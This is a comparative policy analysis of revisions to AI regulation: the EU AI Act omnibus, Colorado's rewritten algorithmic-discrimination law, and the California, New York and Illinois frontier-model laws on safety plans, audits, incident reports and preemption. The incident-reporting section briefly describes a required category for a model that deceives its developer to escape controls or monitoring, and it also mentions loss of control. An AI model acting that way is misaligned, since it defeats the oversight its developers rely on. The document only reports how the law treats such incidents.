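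A company may not sell a system intended for these purposes. It also may not sell a general image generator without taking reasonable steps to prevent such output, if that output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. The ban would cover an unfiltered generator that undresses the person in a photograph on request, but not one with good filters, even if a skilled user could defeat them by substantially modifying the software. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

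EDRi accepts that the harm is severe but thinks the wording is broad enough to cover some lawful adult content. Raposo calls the ban on intimate images a good rule that closes a real gap. Both bans began to apply only on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge their effect.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, also gained authority. Under the 2024 act it could already supervise an AI system built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model, with all the powers of a national market surveillance authority. The AI Omnibus makes this role exclusive and extends it to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also adds AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

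The AI Office now supervises a tool for screening job applicants if the developer of the underlying large language model sells the tool itself, while a national authority supervises one that an unrelated recruitment company builds on the same model. National authorities also remain responsible for most systems in areas with specialised supervision, such as regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

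The new text spells out how the office may inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. The office may also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. One specialised office may deal with large developers better than 27 sets of national authorities. But if the office does not act, a national authority can only request action and wait up to four months to hear whether the office will take the case. The Commission estimated that the extra work would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other jobs. The final law calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to be set in the EU budget.

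The AI Omnibus also adds a duty on suppliers to the list of those that carry specific fines. The 2024 act already required companies that supply models or components for high-risk systems to give the provider the information it needs to comply, but did not attach a specific fine to this duty.

### What stayed the same

The original prohibitions, including the ban on social scoring, and the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models kept their wording. Those duties cover documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing severe risks. The act presumes that a model belongs to this last group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York and California. An industry group quoted by Euronews (2025) called the figure outdated and wanted the Commission to raise it, but the threshold did not change.

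The core requirements for high-risk systems have also barely changed since 2024. A provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documents and logs, give users instructions, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. The main edits concern sensitive data and the simplified form for smaller companies.

This pattern fits poorly with Wilson's theory that duties with concentrated costs are the most vulnerable. The rules on general-purpose models fall on a small number of rich companies and survived intact, while the literacy duty, which fell on almost every business using AI, became weaker. Patashnik's theory fits somewhat better, because the prohibitions and the model duties already applied when the Commission made its proposal. But the literacy duty had started to apply on the same day as the prohibitions, and it still became weaker.

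### Cosmetic changes or a retreat

Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the act's main problems lie in its design: unfinished standards, too few qualified assessors, unclear divisions of responsibility between authorities, and a computing threshold that only a few developers can apply with confidence. A later deadline solves none of these problems, and a provider could still be waiting for a standard in December 2027. She thinks the act demands too much and wanted a deeper reform.

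EDRi calls the same law a rollback, citing the months without protection, the reduced public register and the transfer of machinery. It expects companies to treat every future start date as a chance to reopen a law. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) found a similar split over the EU's wider digital deregulation programme, which industry considered too slow and digital rights groups excessive.

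Whether the changes are nearly cosmetic or a real retreat depends on when a system first goes on sale. A hiring system that first goes on sale in January 2028 will face almost the same duties that the 2024 act contained. If the same system goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, it may never have to meet most of them. The people it evaluates then lose protections, perhaps permanently.

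How long the exemptions last depends on what counts as a significant change in design. AI companies update their products often, so if authorities treat a newly trained model as a significant change, most exemptions could end within a year or two. If only a complete redesign counts, they could last much longer. No authority has had to decide this yet.

"Cosmetic" also poorly describes the new bans and the change for machinery, whose replacement rules do not exist yet. "Rollback" leaves out the changes that made the act stricter and the Commission's requests that failed. EDRi's concern about precedent is harder to dismiss. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a separate proposal to move medical devices to the same part of Annex I as machinery. The AI Act's high-risk duties would then no longer apply directly to medical software such as tools that look for tumours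 in X-rays. Those duties are due to start for medical devices in August 2028, so lawmakers could remove them before any manufacturer has to comply.

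## What changed in Colorado's AI law

The EU postponed its high-risk duties but kept most of them, while Colorado postponed its equivalent duties and then removed them. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) made firms responsible for preventing discrimination by their AI systems. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, focuses instead on what firms must tell people and do for them when a decision goes against them.

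### The two texts

Both acts cover decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services. Only the 2024 act covered legal services.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers take reasonable care to protect people from it | No such duty; other discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk-management programme | Required of deployers | None |
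| Impact assessment | Every year, and after substantial modifications | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice before a decision | To the person directly, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, type and source of data | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; more on request |
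| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible, with an exception for the person's own interest | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Required by 1 January 2027 on explanations, correction and review |
| Chance to correct a breach | A defence for firms that find and fix their own breaches and follow a recognised risk framework | 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |
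| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The 2026 act also expands an existing duty to keep records for three years. Deployers previously had to keep their impact assessments for three years after they stopped using a system. The duty now extends to developers and to any records needed to prove compliance, but firms have less to record because the act no longer requires impact assessments.

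The 60-day cure period does not protect firms that break the law knowingly or repeatedly, and fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. The clause that creates the cure period also requires the attorney general to report each January, starting in 2028, on the cases he has brought and the cure periods he has offered. The clause expires on 1 January 2030, so he will have to publish only two reports unless the legislature renews it.

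The new act widened some exemptions and removed others. Hospitals, health insurers and other organisations under the federal health privacy law are now exempt from most of the act, except when they make employment decisions. The 2024 act exempted them only for certain low-risk recommendations. Banks lost an exemption that depended on equivalent supervision by a banking regulator, although lenders may still use their federal credit notices if these also meet Colorado's requirements. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees also lost their exemption, and the new act applies to organisations of any size (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). This has little effect on small firms, because the duties they had been exempt from no longer exist for anyone.

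One duty partly moved to another law. The 2024 act required firms to tell consumers when they were interacting with AI, unless it was obvious. The 2026 act drops this requirement, but the Chatbot Safety Act, passed the same year, imposes it on chatbot operators, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

### A rejected job applicant

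Suppose a woman applies for a job at a Denver logistics company with 400 employees. Software from an outside developer scores each application from 0 to 100, and a recruiter sees the score before deciding whom to interview. The software wrongly records a two-year gap in her employment and gives her 48, and the recruiter rejects her.

Under the 2024 act, the company would have had to do much of its work before she applied. It would have needed a programme for managing the risk of discrimination, an up-to-date impact assessment, and a yearly check that the software was not discriminating. It would also have had to tell her about the software before the decision. After rejecting her, it would have had to give its principal reasons, explain how far the score contributed, and name the type and source of the data. She could then have corrected her employment dates and appealed the decision to a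 human reviewer.

Under the 2026 act, a company that uses software to score job applicants can meet its first duty with a prominent notice beside the online application form. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the score's role in plain language, but it no longer has to state its principal reasons for the rejection. An applicant who asks can learn the software's name, its developer and the sources of its data, as far as the developer has supplied this information. The applicant can have employment dates corrected, but not the score.

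Her right to human review is weaker in one respect and stronger in another. If the company rejects 10,000 people a year, 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, they would take 250 hours a year. The reviews are clearly technically feasible, but the company could argue that they are not commercially reasonable. The right is stronger because the 2026 act requires a trained reviewer who considers the primary evidence, has the authority to change the decision and does not default to the software's output. The 2024 act did not define human review, so a recruiter who glanced at the score and confirmed it might have satisfied it.

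The new act also covers fewer decisions. The 2024 act applied if the score assisted the decision and was capable of changing it, while the 2026 act applies only if the score affected the outcome. If the recruiter would have rejected the applicant whatever her score, because she lacked a forklift licence the job required, she might have no right to an explanation under the new act.

The largest difference concerns harm that no single applicant can see. If the software recommends 30% of qualified men for interview but only 20% of equally qualified women, each rejected woman learns only about her own case. The annual review in the 2024 act should have led the company to compare the two groups, and the company had to inform the attorney general if it found discrimination. The 2026 act does not require anyone to make that comparison.

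She could still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. The 2026 act requires courts to divide liability between the developer and the company according to fault. If a court awarded $100,000 and found the developer 70% at fault, the developer's share would be $70,000. The developer could not use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the company. This liability gives developers a reason to test their software only if they expect someone to notice the pattern and sue.

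### Repair or removal

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the rewrite as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. Some evidence supports this view. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* records complaints that the 2024 act was too complex and burdensome, and a law that firms cannot follow does not protect people. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 act and its replacement, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. This suggests that he found the new text acceptable, though not necessarily that he preferred it.

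The opposing view is that the legislature removed the part of the law meant to prevent discrimination and kept the part that helps people respond to a decision. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* calls the new framework "decidedly narrower" and lists the duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments among the omissions. If the legislature had wanted only to reduce the burden, it could have required assessments every three years, or only from large employers. It abolished them before any firm had experience of doing them under the act, so complaints about their cost were based on predictions.

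The changes to notices and human review can fairly be called a repair, since these are now cheaper to provide and in places more precise. But the legislature also removed duties on discrimination and put nothing comparable in their place, so "repair" does not describe those changes.

### Why the legislature rewrote the act

Governor Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. DCI Consulting reports that attempts to amend the act failed in the regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, legislators only postponed it, and Polis convened a working group to design a replacement.

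The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), dates from March. On 9 April xAI sued to block the 2024 act, partly on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department later joined the suit. A court order of 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*) paused enforcement. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and both chambers had passed it by 9 May.

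According to the National Law Review, xAI's suit at least partly influenced the narrower approach. But the suit came too late to cause the law's basic design, which was already in the March draft. That draft proposed to repeal and replace the 2024 provisions, and it defined automated decision-making technology much as the signed act does. It also contained the three-year record-keeping duty and a role for the attorney general's rules, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. The suit may have helped the bill pass so quickly. Federal pressure could still have affected the working group, because President Trump had already issued his order against state AI laws in December 2025.

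Comparing the two acts cannot separate the effects of these causes. The governor's doubts, the complaints about cost, the federal pressure and the approaching start date all added pressure to scale back the law, and the legislature removed several duties in a single bill. Notices may have survived because they cost little, because consumer groups defended them, or because lenders already send similar ones under federal law. Comparing the March draft with the May act would give better evidence of the suit's effect, since xAI sued between the two. Comparing Colorado with states that considered the same duties without being sued would also help.

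### The rules and the lawsuit in December 2026

The 2026 act and its repeal of the old provisions both take effect on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the law therefore imposes the 2024 duties from 30 June 2026 until the end of the year. The court order stops Attorney General Phil Weiser from enforcing them. The repeal comes 959 days after the governor signed the 2024 act, rather than 727, if counted to the day it takes effect.

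Weiser published draft rules for the new act on 11 August. He promised a revised draft by 23 September but issued it on 6 October, which left 20 days before the public hearing. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* found that the August draft went well beyond the statute in specifying what employers must tell rejected applicants and who may conduct a human review.

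The revised draft addresses cases like the missing forklift licence. It presumes that a score influenced a decision if the score concerned the applicant, the recruiter saw it, and the outcome was consistent with the score. The company can rebut this by showing, for example, that the recruiter independently reviewed other substantial information. Crenshaw (2026) objects that the test confuses correlation with causation in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The test will cover some decisions that a recruiter would have made without the score. But without the presumption, the applicant would have to show how the recruiter reached the decision, and the company holds nearly all the evidence.

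Crenshaw also opposes a rule requiring companies to name their data sources, including individual data brokers, and would let them disclose only categories such as "public records". If the applicant with the wrong employment dates learns only that they came from a data broker, she cannot ask that broker to correct them, and the next employer may receive the same error. The statute lists "types, categories, and sources" separately, which favours the attorney general's reading.

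The Chamber wants the rules' obligations to begin at least twelve months after the final version is published. Its alternatives include a grace period or staged start dates. Technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the tight schedule at the 26 October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Weiser has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. He can decide when the details in his rules take effect, but he cannot change when the statute's duties start, which is 1 January. Consumer groups pressed him in the opposite direction, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified at the same hearing in favour of stronger rules.

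No final rules appear to be public as of early December 2026. The act does not make its January start conditional on final rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way. If the rules are late, firms will have to meet the statutory duties without the details the rules are meant to provide.

The court may nevertheless give businesses much of the extra time they want. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that xAI's suit was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. Since the April order also covers the new act, final rules on 31 December would give xAI until 28 January just to request its injunction. Firms would have to comply from 1 January, but the state could not penalise them for early breaches.

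Enforcement may be modest even after the pause ends. For the financial year that includes the act's first six months, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement it, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

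## What changed in the laws on frontier models

Colorado's legislature removed its strictest duties after enacting them, but the laws on frontier models lost many of theirs while they were still bills. The comparison therefore starts with a California bill that never became law.

### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some models made by training these further. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

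Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that developers should have to adopt safety protocols and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

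Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published a report in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the senator who had written the vetoed bill, based a new bill on that report. Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
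| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | All developers of covered models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Written before training, published in redacted form | Published, and the developer must follow it |
| Release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
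| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Checks by computing providers on large customers | Required | Not required |

The computing threshold survived despite Newsom's criticism, while the audits and the shutdown requirement, which his veto message did not mention, were dropped. His stated reasons would therefore have been a poor guide to which provisions would last. The threshold may have survived because a crude threshold matters less when the duties attached to it are light. If it covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer only has to do some paperwork.

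The audit requirement outlasted the veto but was later dropped from SB 53. The bill tracker LegiPlex describes a draft that still required annual audits by independent third parties. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, covers the amendments of 5 September and does not list an audit among the duties. The Assembly passed the bill a week later by 45 votes to 7. The analysis also quotes supporters who believed that the attorney general could update the definition of a large developer. The enacted law instead has a state department recommend changes each year.

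SB 53 still mentions outside evaluators. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, for each new model, publish how much they were involved. But the law sets no minimum, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

### New York's three texts

New York's RAISE Act changed more often than California's law, but Governor Hochul signed the same text in December 2025 that the legislature had passed in June. She could not rewrite the bill before signing it, so her changes came in a second bill, the chapter amendment of March 2026.

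According to MultiState, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's. She and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, settled on a version that borrowed much of California's text and kept some of New York's. She objected in her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

| Subject | Introduced in March 2025 | Passed in June 2025 and signed in December | Amended in March 2026 |
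|---|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Section on whistleblowers | Yes | None | None |
| Distilled models | Covered | Covered if they cost more than $5 million | Not covered |
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Same | Annual revenue above $500 million |
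| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger to life |
| Start date | 90th day after becoming law | Same | 1 January 2027 |

The Senate passed the original bill by 58 votes to 1 in June 2025, according to PRIA's page on the bill, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. PRIA reports that the Senate passed the weaker replacement by the same margin in January 2026. These votes are weak evidence of what legislators wanted, because senators passed the replacement to carry out an agreement that the governor had made a condition of signing.

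The procedure also left a short gap, because the original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the 90th day after Hochul signed it, but she did not sign the amendment until 27 March. Although the legislature had finished with the amendment on 11 March, Hochul received it only on 20 March. Read literally, the original act therefore banned the release of unreasonably dangerous frontier models in New York for eight days. Prosecution was never likely, since everyone involved knew a replacement was coming.

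The amendment changed the start date immediately, so the delay took effect after 98 days. Only the rewritten duties take the full 378 days to come into force.

### When the audits and whistleblower rules fell

Sources disagree about when New York dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from its frontier AI law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes both removals to the March 2026 amendment, but MultiState says legislators had already removed them in an earlier round of changes.

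The bill texts confirm MultiState's account. The version introduced on 27 March 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) required a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. A separate section barred the developer from punishing employees who reported serious risks. The version that legislators printed on 9 June and passed three days later (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) contains neither provision. Legislators removed them in either that version or the one printed on 3 June.

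Cooley probably compared the amendment with an outdated draft. Cooley also says that a large developer must have spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model, a condition that appears in the March 2025 definition but not in the one that passed.

The audits and whistleblower protections in New York's bill were removed before it became law, so their removal was not a revision of the law. Counting it as one would exaggerate how much the 2026 amendment cut and hide how much the bill had lost in the legislature. Bores said the whistleblower section was dropped because his office thought New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct.

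The June 2025 changes did more than remove those two sections. The original bill would have required some companies to publish a safety protocol before training their first large model, and would have let courts disregard a corporate structure that a developer had set up to avoid liability. Both provisions were gone by the time the bill passed.

### What New York removed after signing

The ban on risky releases was the most important duty that New York enacted and then removed. Under the act as signed, a developer could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk. The ban could apply, for example, if tests showed that a new model could guide a person with little training through making a dangerous pathogen, and that users could easily get around its safeguards. It also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

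Under the amended act, the developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model. It must also follow its published safety plan, known in the act as a frontier AI framework. If the developer has promised in its framework to withhold any model with this ability, releasing one breaks the law. If it has promised only that a senior committee will review the results, it may release the model after that review. The developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

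Hochul's complaint that the original act lacked specificity is partly justified. The act did not say how much risk was unreasonable, so a developer would have had to guess how a court might judge a new kind of danger. But courts already apply similar standards in negligence cases, and a precise limit would be hard to write for models whose abilities keep changing. The amended act avoids the problem by letting each developer choose its own limits.

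The amendment also removed the act's specific coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one to gain similar abilities at a lower cost. The signed act covered a model that a developer had spent $6 million distilling from a frontier model. The amended act covers such a model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, which is unlikely at that price. This change goes against Newsom's warning about small models, although the amendment was meant to bring New York closer to the law he had signed.

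Replacing the spending test with a revenue test also narrowed the law. A new company that has raised $3 billion from investors and spent $400 million training a frontier model, but earns only $50 million a year, would have been a large developer under the signed act. Under the amended act, it would not have to publish a framework. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about each model, but it would face no fine for failing to do so, because the act's penalties for these breaches apply only to large developers.

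Fines changed both before and after enactment. The table shows the maximum fine for a developer that has spent $500 million on computing to train its only frontier model.

| Text | First violation | Later violations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as vetoed | $50 million | $150 million |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | $25 million | $75 million |
| RAISE Act, as signed | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million | $3 million |
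| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 1047 reserved these fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In New York, the switch from a percentage to a fixed sum in June 2025 raised the maximum first fine for some developers. The original bill set it at 5% of computing costs, so a developer that had spent $150 million faced at most $7.5 million, compared with $10 million in the version that passed. The tenfold cut in 2026 applied to every large developer. It lowered the maximum for a first violation to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

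### The same deadline for fewer incidents

The 72-hour deadline for incident reports seems to be the provision of New York's law that most clearly survived the amendment, although the amendment changed what a developer has to report. The deadline is still much shorter than California's 15 days, and law firms list it among the main differences between the two laws.

The signed act covered incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The amended act, as published on the New York State Senate's website, covers unauthorised access to the weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. It covers loss of control over a model only if that causes death or injury, or if other harm follows from a catastrophic risk.

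If hackers copied the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons, the signed act would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours. The amended act would not require the developer to report it as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt, when the warning would be much less useful. Data security laws might still require a report.

Developers must still report one type of incident even if no one is injured. If a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, the developer must report it when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The signed act had no category specifically for deception, although its broader wording would have covered some cases. The amended definition matches California's, so both states now cover the same short list of incidents, but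 their reporting deadlines differ.

The duty to publish a safety plan survived more fully. The amended act requires more detail on some subjects, including how a developer manages risks from models it uses only internally. It also lowers the threshold for the relevant harm from 100 or more deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. But it drops the attorney general's right to see the plan on request, with redactions only where federal law required them, and the developer's duty to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Developers must keep the unredacted plan for five years.

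In both states, requirements for developers to publish their own plans and reports survived better than provisions for outsiders to check them. One likely reason is that the leading companies were already publishing such plans. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that major developers had made this an industry practice, and New York's amendment contains a similar finding. A group of SB 53's supporters, quoted in the Senate's analysis, called the bill's requirements minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily.

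Turning a voluntary practice into law still has some effect. A company can no longer stop publishing its plan when competition gets tougher, and a large developer can be fined for breaking its own promises. These duties may also last longer, because companies that already meet them would save little from repeal.

### What New York added

The amendment created an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries partly replace the ban on risky internal use, but they don't give the office the power to stop such use.

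Large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it every two years and name their main owners, meaning anyone with a stake of at least 5% in a privately held company or 50% in a publicly traded one. A developer that fails to file can be penalized $1,000 a day. Large developers also share the office's running costs, so its work depends less on the state budget.

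The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting requirements. For example, it could try to require companies to report stolen weights even when nobody has been hurt. It is less clear whether the office could go beyond reporting. Davis Polk (2026) advises companies to watch the department's rulemaking. California's law does not give its agency such broad power.

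The amendment weakened the law by removing a limit on what developers may do, but it also strengthened oversight by giving New York a regulator with a steady income and regular access to information. If the regulator finds serious problems, the legislature will have better evidence for restoring stricter duties. From 2028 the regulator must also publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

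### Dropped provisions return

Without waiting for that evidence, Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, introduced *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) in the New York State Senate on 15 May, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendment. The bill would require the new office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, so that the frameworks prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This would address the law's main weakness, which is that it lets companies write their own limits. The Senate's page lists the bill as in committee.

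Illinois enacted an audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Its Senate Bill 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, and it also protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported from the ceremony, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July. Developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The maximum fines, $1 million and $3 million, match those in New York's amended law.

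The deletion of a provision from one bill is weak evidence that it is politically impossible. Newsom vetoed a bill containing the audit requirement in 2024, and legislators removed the requirement from bills in New York and California in 2025, but Illinois enacted it in 2026. By then New York and California had already enacted the publication and reporting duties, so Illinois could copy most of its law and add audits as the one major new requirement.

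The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The legislature therefore has a full year after the law takes effect to change the audit duty before anyone has performed an audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement for small companies never took effect, because the Securities and Exchange Commission kept postponing it until Congress exempted them. An Illinois developer with over $500 million in revenue, however, cannot seek an exemption on the grounds that it is small.

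A compliance audit also has limits. If a developer's framework promises to test each model for its ability to assist cyberattacks, an auditor can check whether the tests took place, but the developer may still pass even if the framework sets a dangerously high threshold for acting on the results. Illinois's audits and the minimum standards proposed in New York would therefore work better together than alone.

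California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, revived the outside review of AI models in SB 1047 but made it voluntary rather than mandatory. Under the 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify models, and developers could have used a certificate as a defence if sued over an injury or damage to property. This could be valuable to a company that fears lawsuits, but it would also move some of the risk of an inadequate check from the developer to the injured person.

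Federal proposals have also revived the idea of stopping a dangerous release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Drafts from 2026 would let officials block models. These proposals are closer to the ban New York removed than to the states' current reporting laws.

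A provision that one state drops can still affect companies there if another state adopts it. A developer that operates nationwide will have to undergo audits under Illinois law even though New York does not require them. Davis Wright Tremaine says that the three state laws have created a de facto national standard. According to Dougherty, Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Someone who tracks only one state's law could therefore conclude that a duty has disappeared when the same companies still have to perform it.

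### Preemption as revision from above

Congress could block enforcement of all three laws by passing a statute that displaces state rules on frontier models. The text of the state laws would not change, and the RAISE Act, for example, would remain in New York's code. Every duty would therefore appear to have survived in a comparison of legal texts.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. California's SB 53 became law three months later. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) suggested that, without federal standards, other states might follow SB 53, and New York and Illinois did.

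President Trump's order of December 2025 tried to reduce state regulation without a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the order told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and calls the California and New York laws potential prime targets. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Federal pressure may have prompted the amendments, but aligning New York with California also answered her own complaints about the bill. Similar rules in both states weaken the argument that companies face an unworkable patchwork of state laws.

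The White House has since asked Congress to override state laws, including those on AI development. Under New York's amended act, the new office can let companies follow a federal standard for reporting incidents if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. According to Davis Polk, no such federal standard existed when Hochul signed the amendment. This clause could not protect the act's other requirements if Congress decided to override them.

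States also use preemption. SB 53 overrides any law on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk that a California city or county adopted on or after 1 January 2025. This prevents rules from varying within California, although SB 53 itself adds to the variation between states. Companies can reasonably want uniform rules within a state or across the country, but that doesn't settle how strict the rules should be.

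A federal override can also be temporary. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state law for three years. If an override of that length covered the Illinois audits and began on 1 July 2027, companies would not need their first audit until at least July 2030, four years after Pritzker signed the law. Under the categories used for other revisions, this would be a delay imposed by another government. The delay could become permanent if Congress renewed the override or Illinois repealed the audit requirement in the meantime.

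A permanent override would be closer to a repeal, unless Congress replaced the state duties with its own. Congress could, for instance, displace the state reporting rules but give a federal agency the power to block a dangerous model, which would be a stronger form of the provision that New York abandoned. Whether such a law protected the public better would depend on how willing the agency was to use that power.

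Congress had not enacted an override by early December 2026. Any bill it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress takes office, will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days earlier, on 1 January.

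## AI rules that governments can change without a new statute

Tsebelis argues that laws change more slowly when more players must agree. If so, rules made by presidents, ministries and agencies should change sooner than statutes. For example, a president can cancel a predecessor's order on the first day in office, while Congress needs majorities in both houses to override a state's AI law.

| Rule | Starting point | First major change | Interval | Did the main duties already apply? |
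|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Signed 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | 448 days | Many did |
| Budget office memo M-24-10 (US) | Issued 28 March 2024 | Replaced 3 April 2025 | 371 days | Yes, for four months |
| Chip-export "diffusion" rule (US) | Published 15 January 2025 | Enforcement dropped 13 May 2025 | 118 days | No |
| Generative AI measures (China) | Draft published 11 April 2023 | Final text published 13 July 2023 | 93 days | No |
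| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Promulgated 21 January 2025 | Fines suspended from 22 January 2026 | 366 days | No; they began the same day |

All five intervals are shorter than the AI Act's 774 days and Colorado's 557. But the first three ended soon after a change of president, so their length partly reflects how late in President Biden's term his administration acted. If Biden had signed his order in his first month, it would probably have lasted almost four years.

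### The order and what outlived it

Executive Order 14110 told federal agencies to write standards and guidance on AI. It also required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancels it along with 77 other orders and memoranda, and gives no reason specific to AI.

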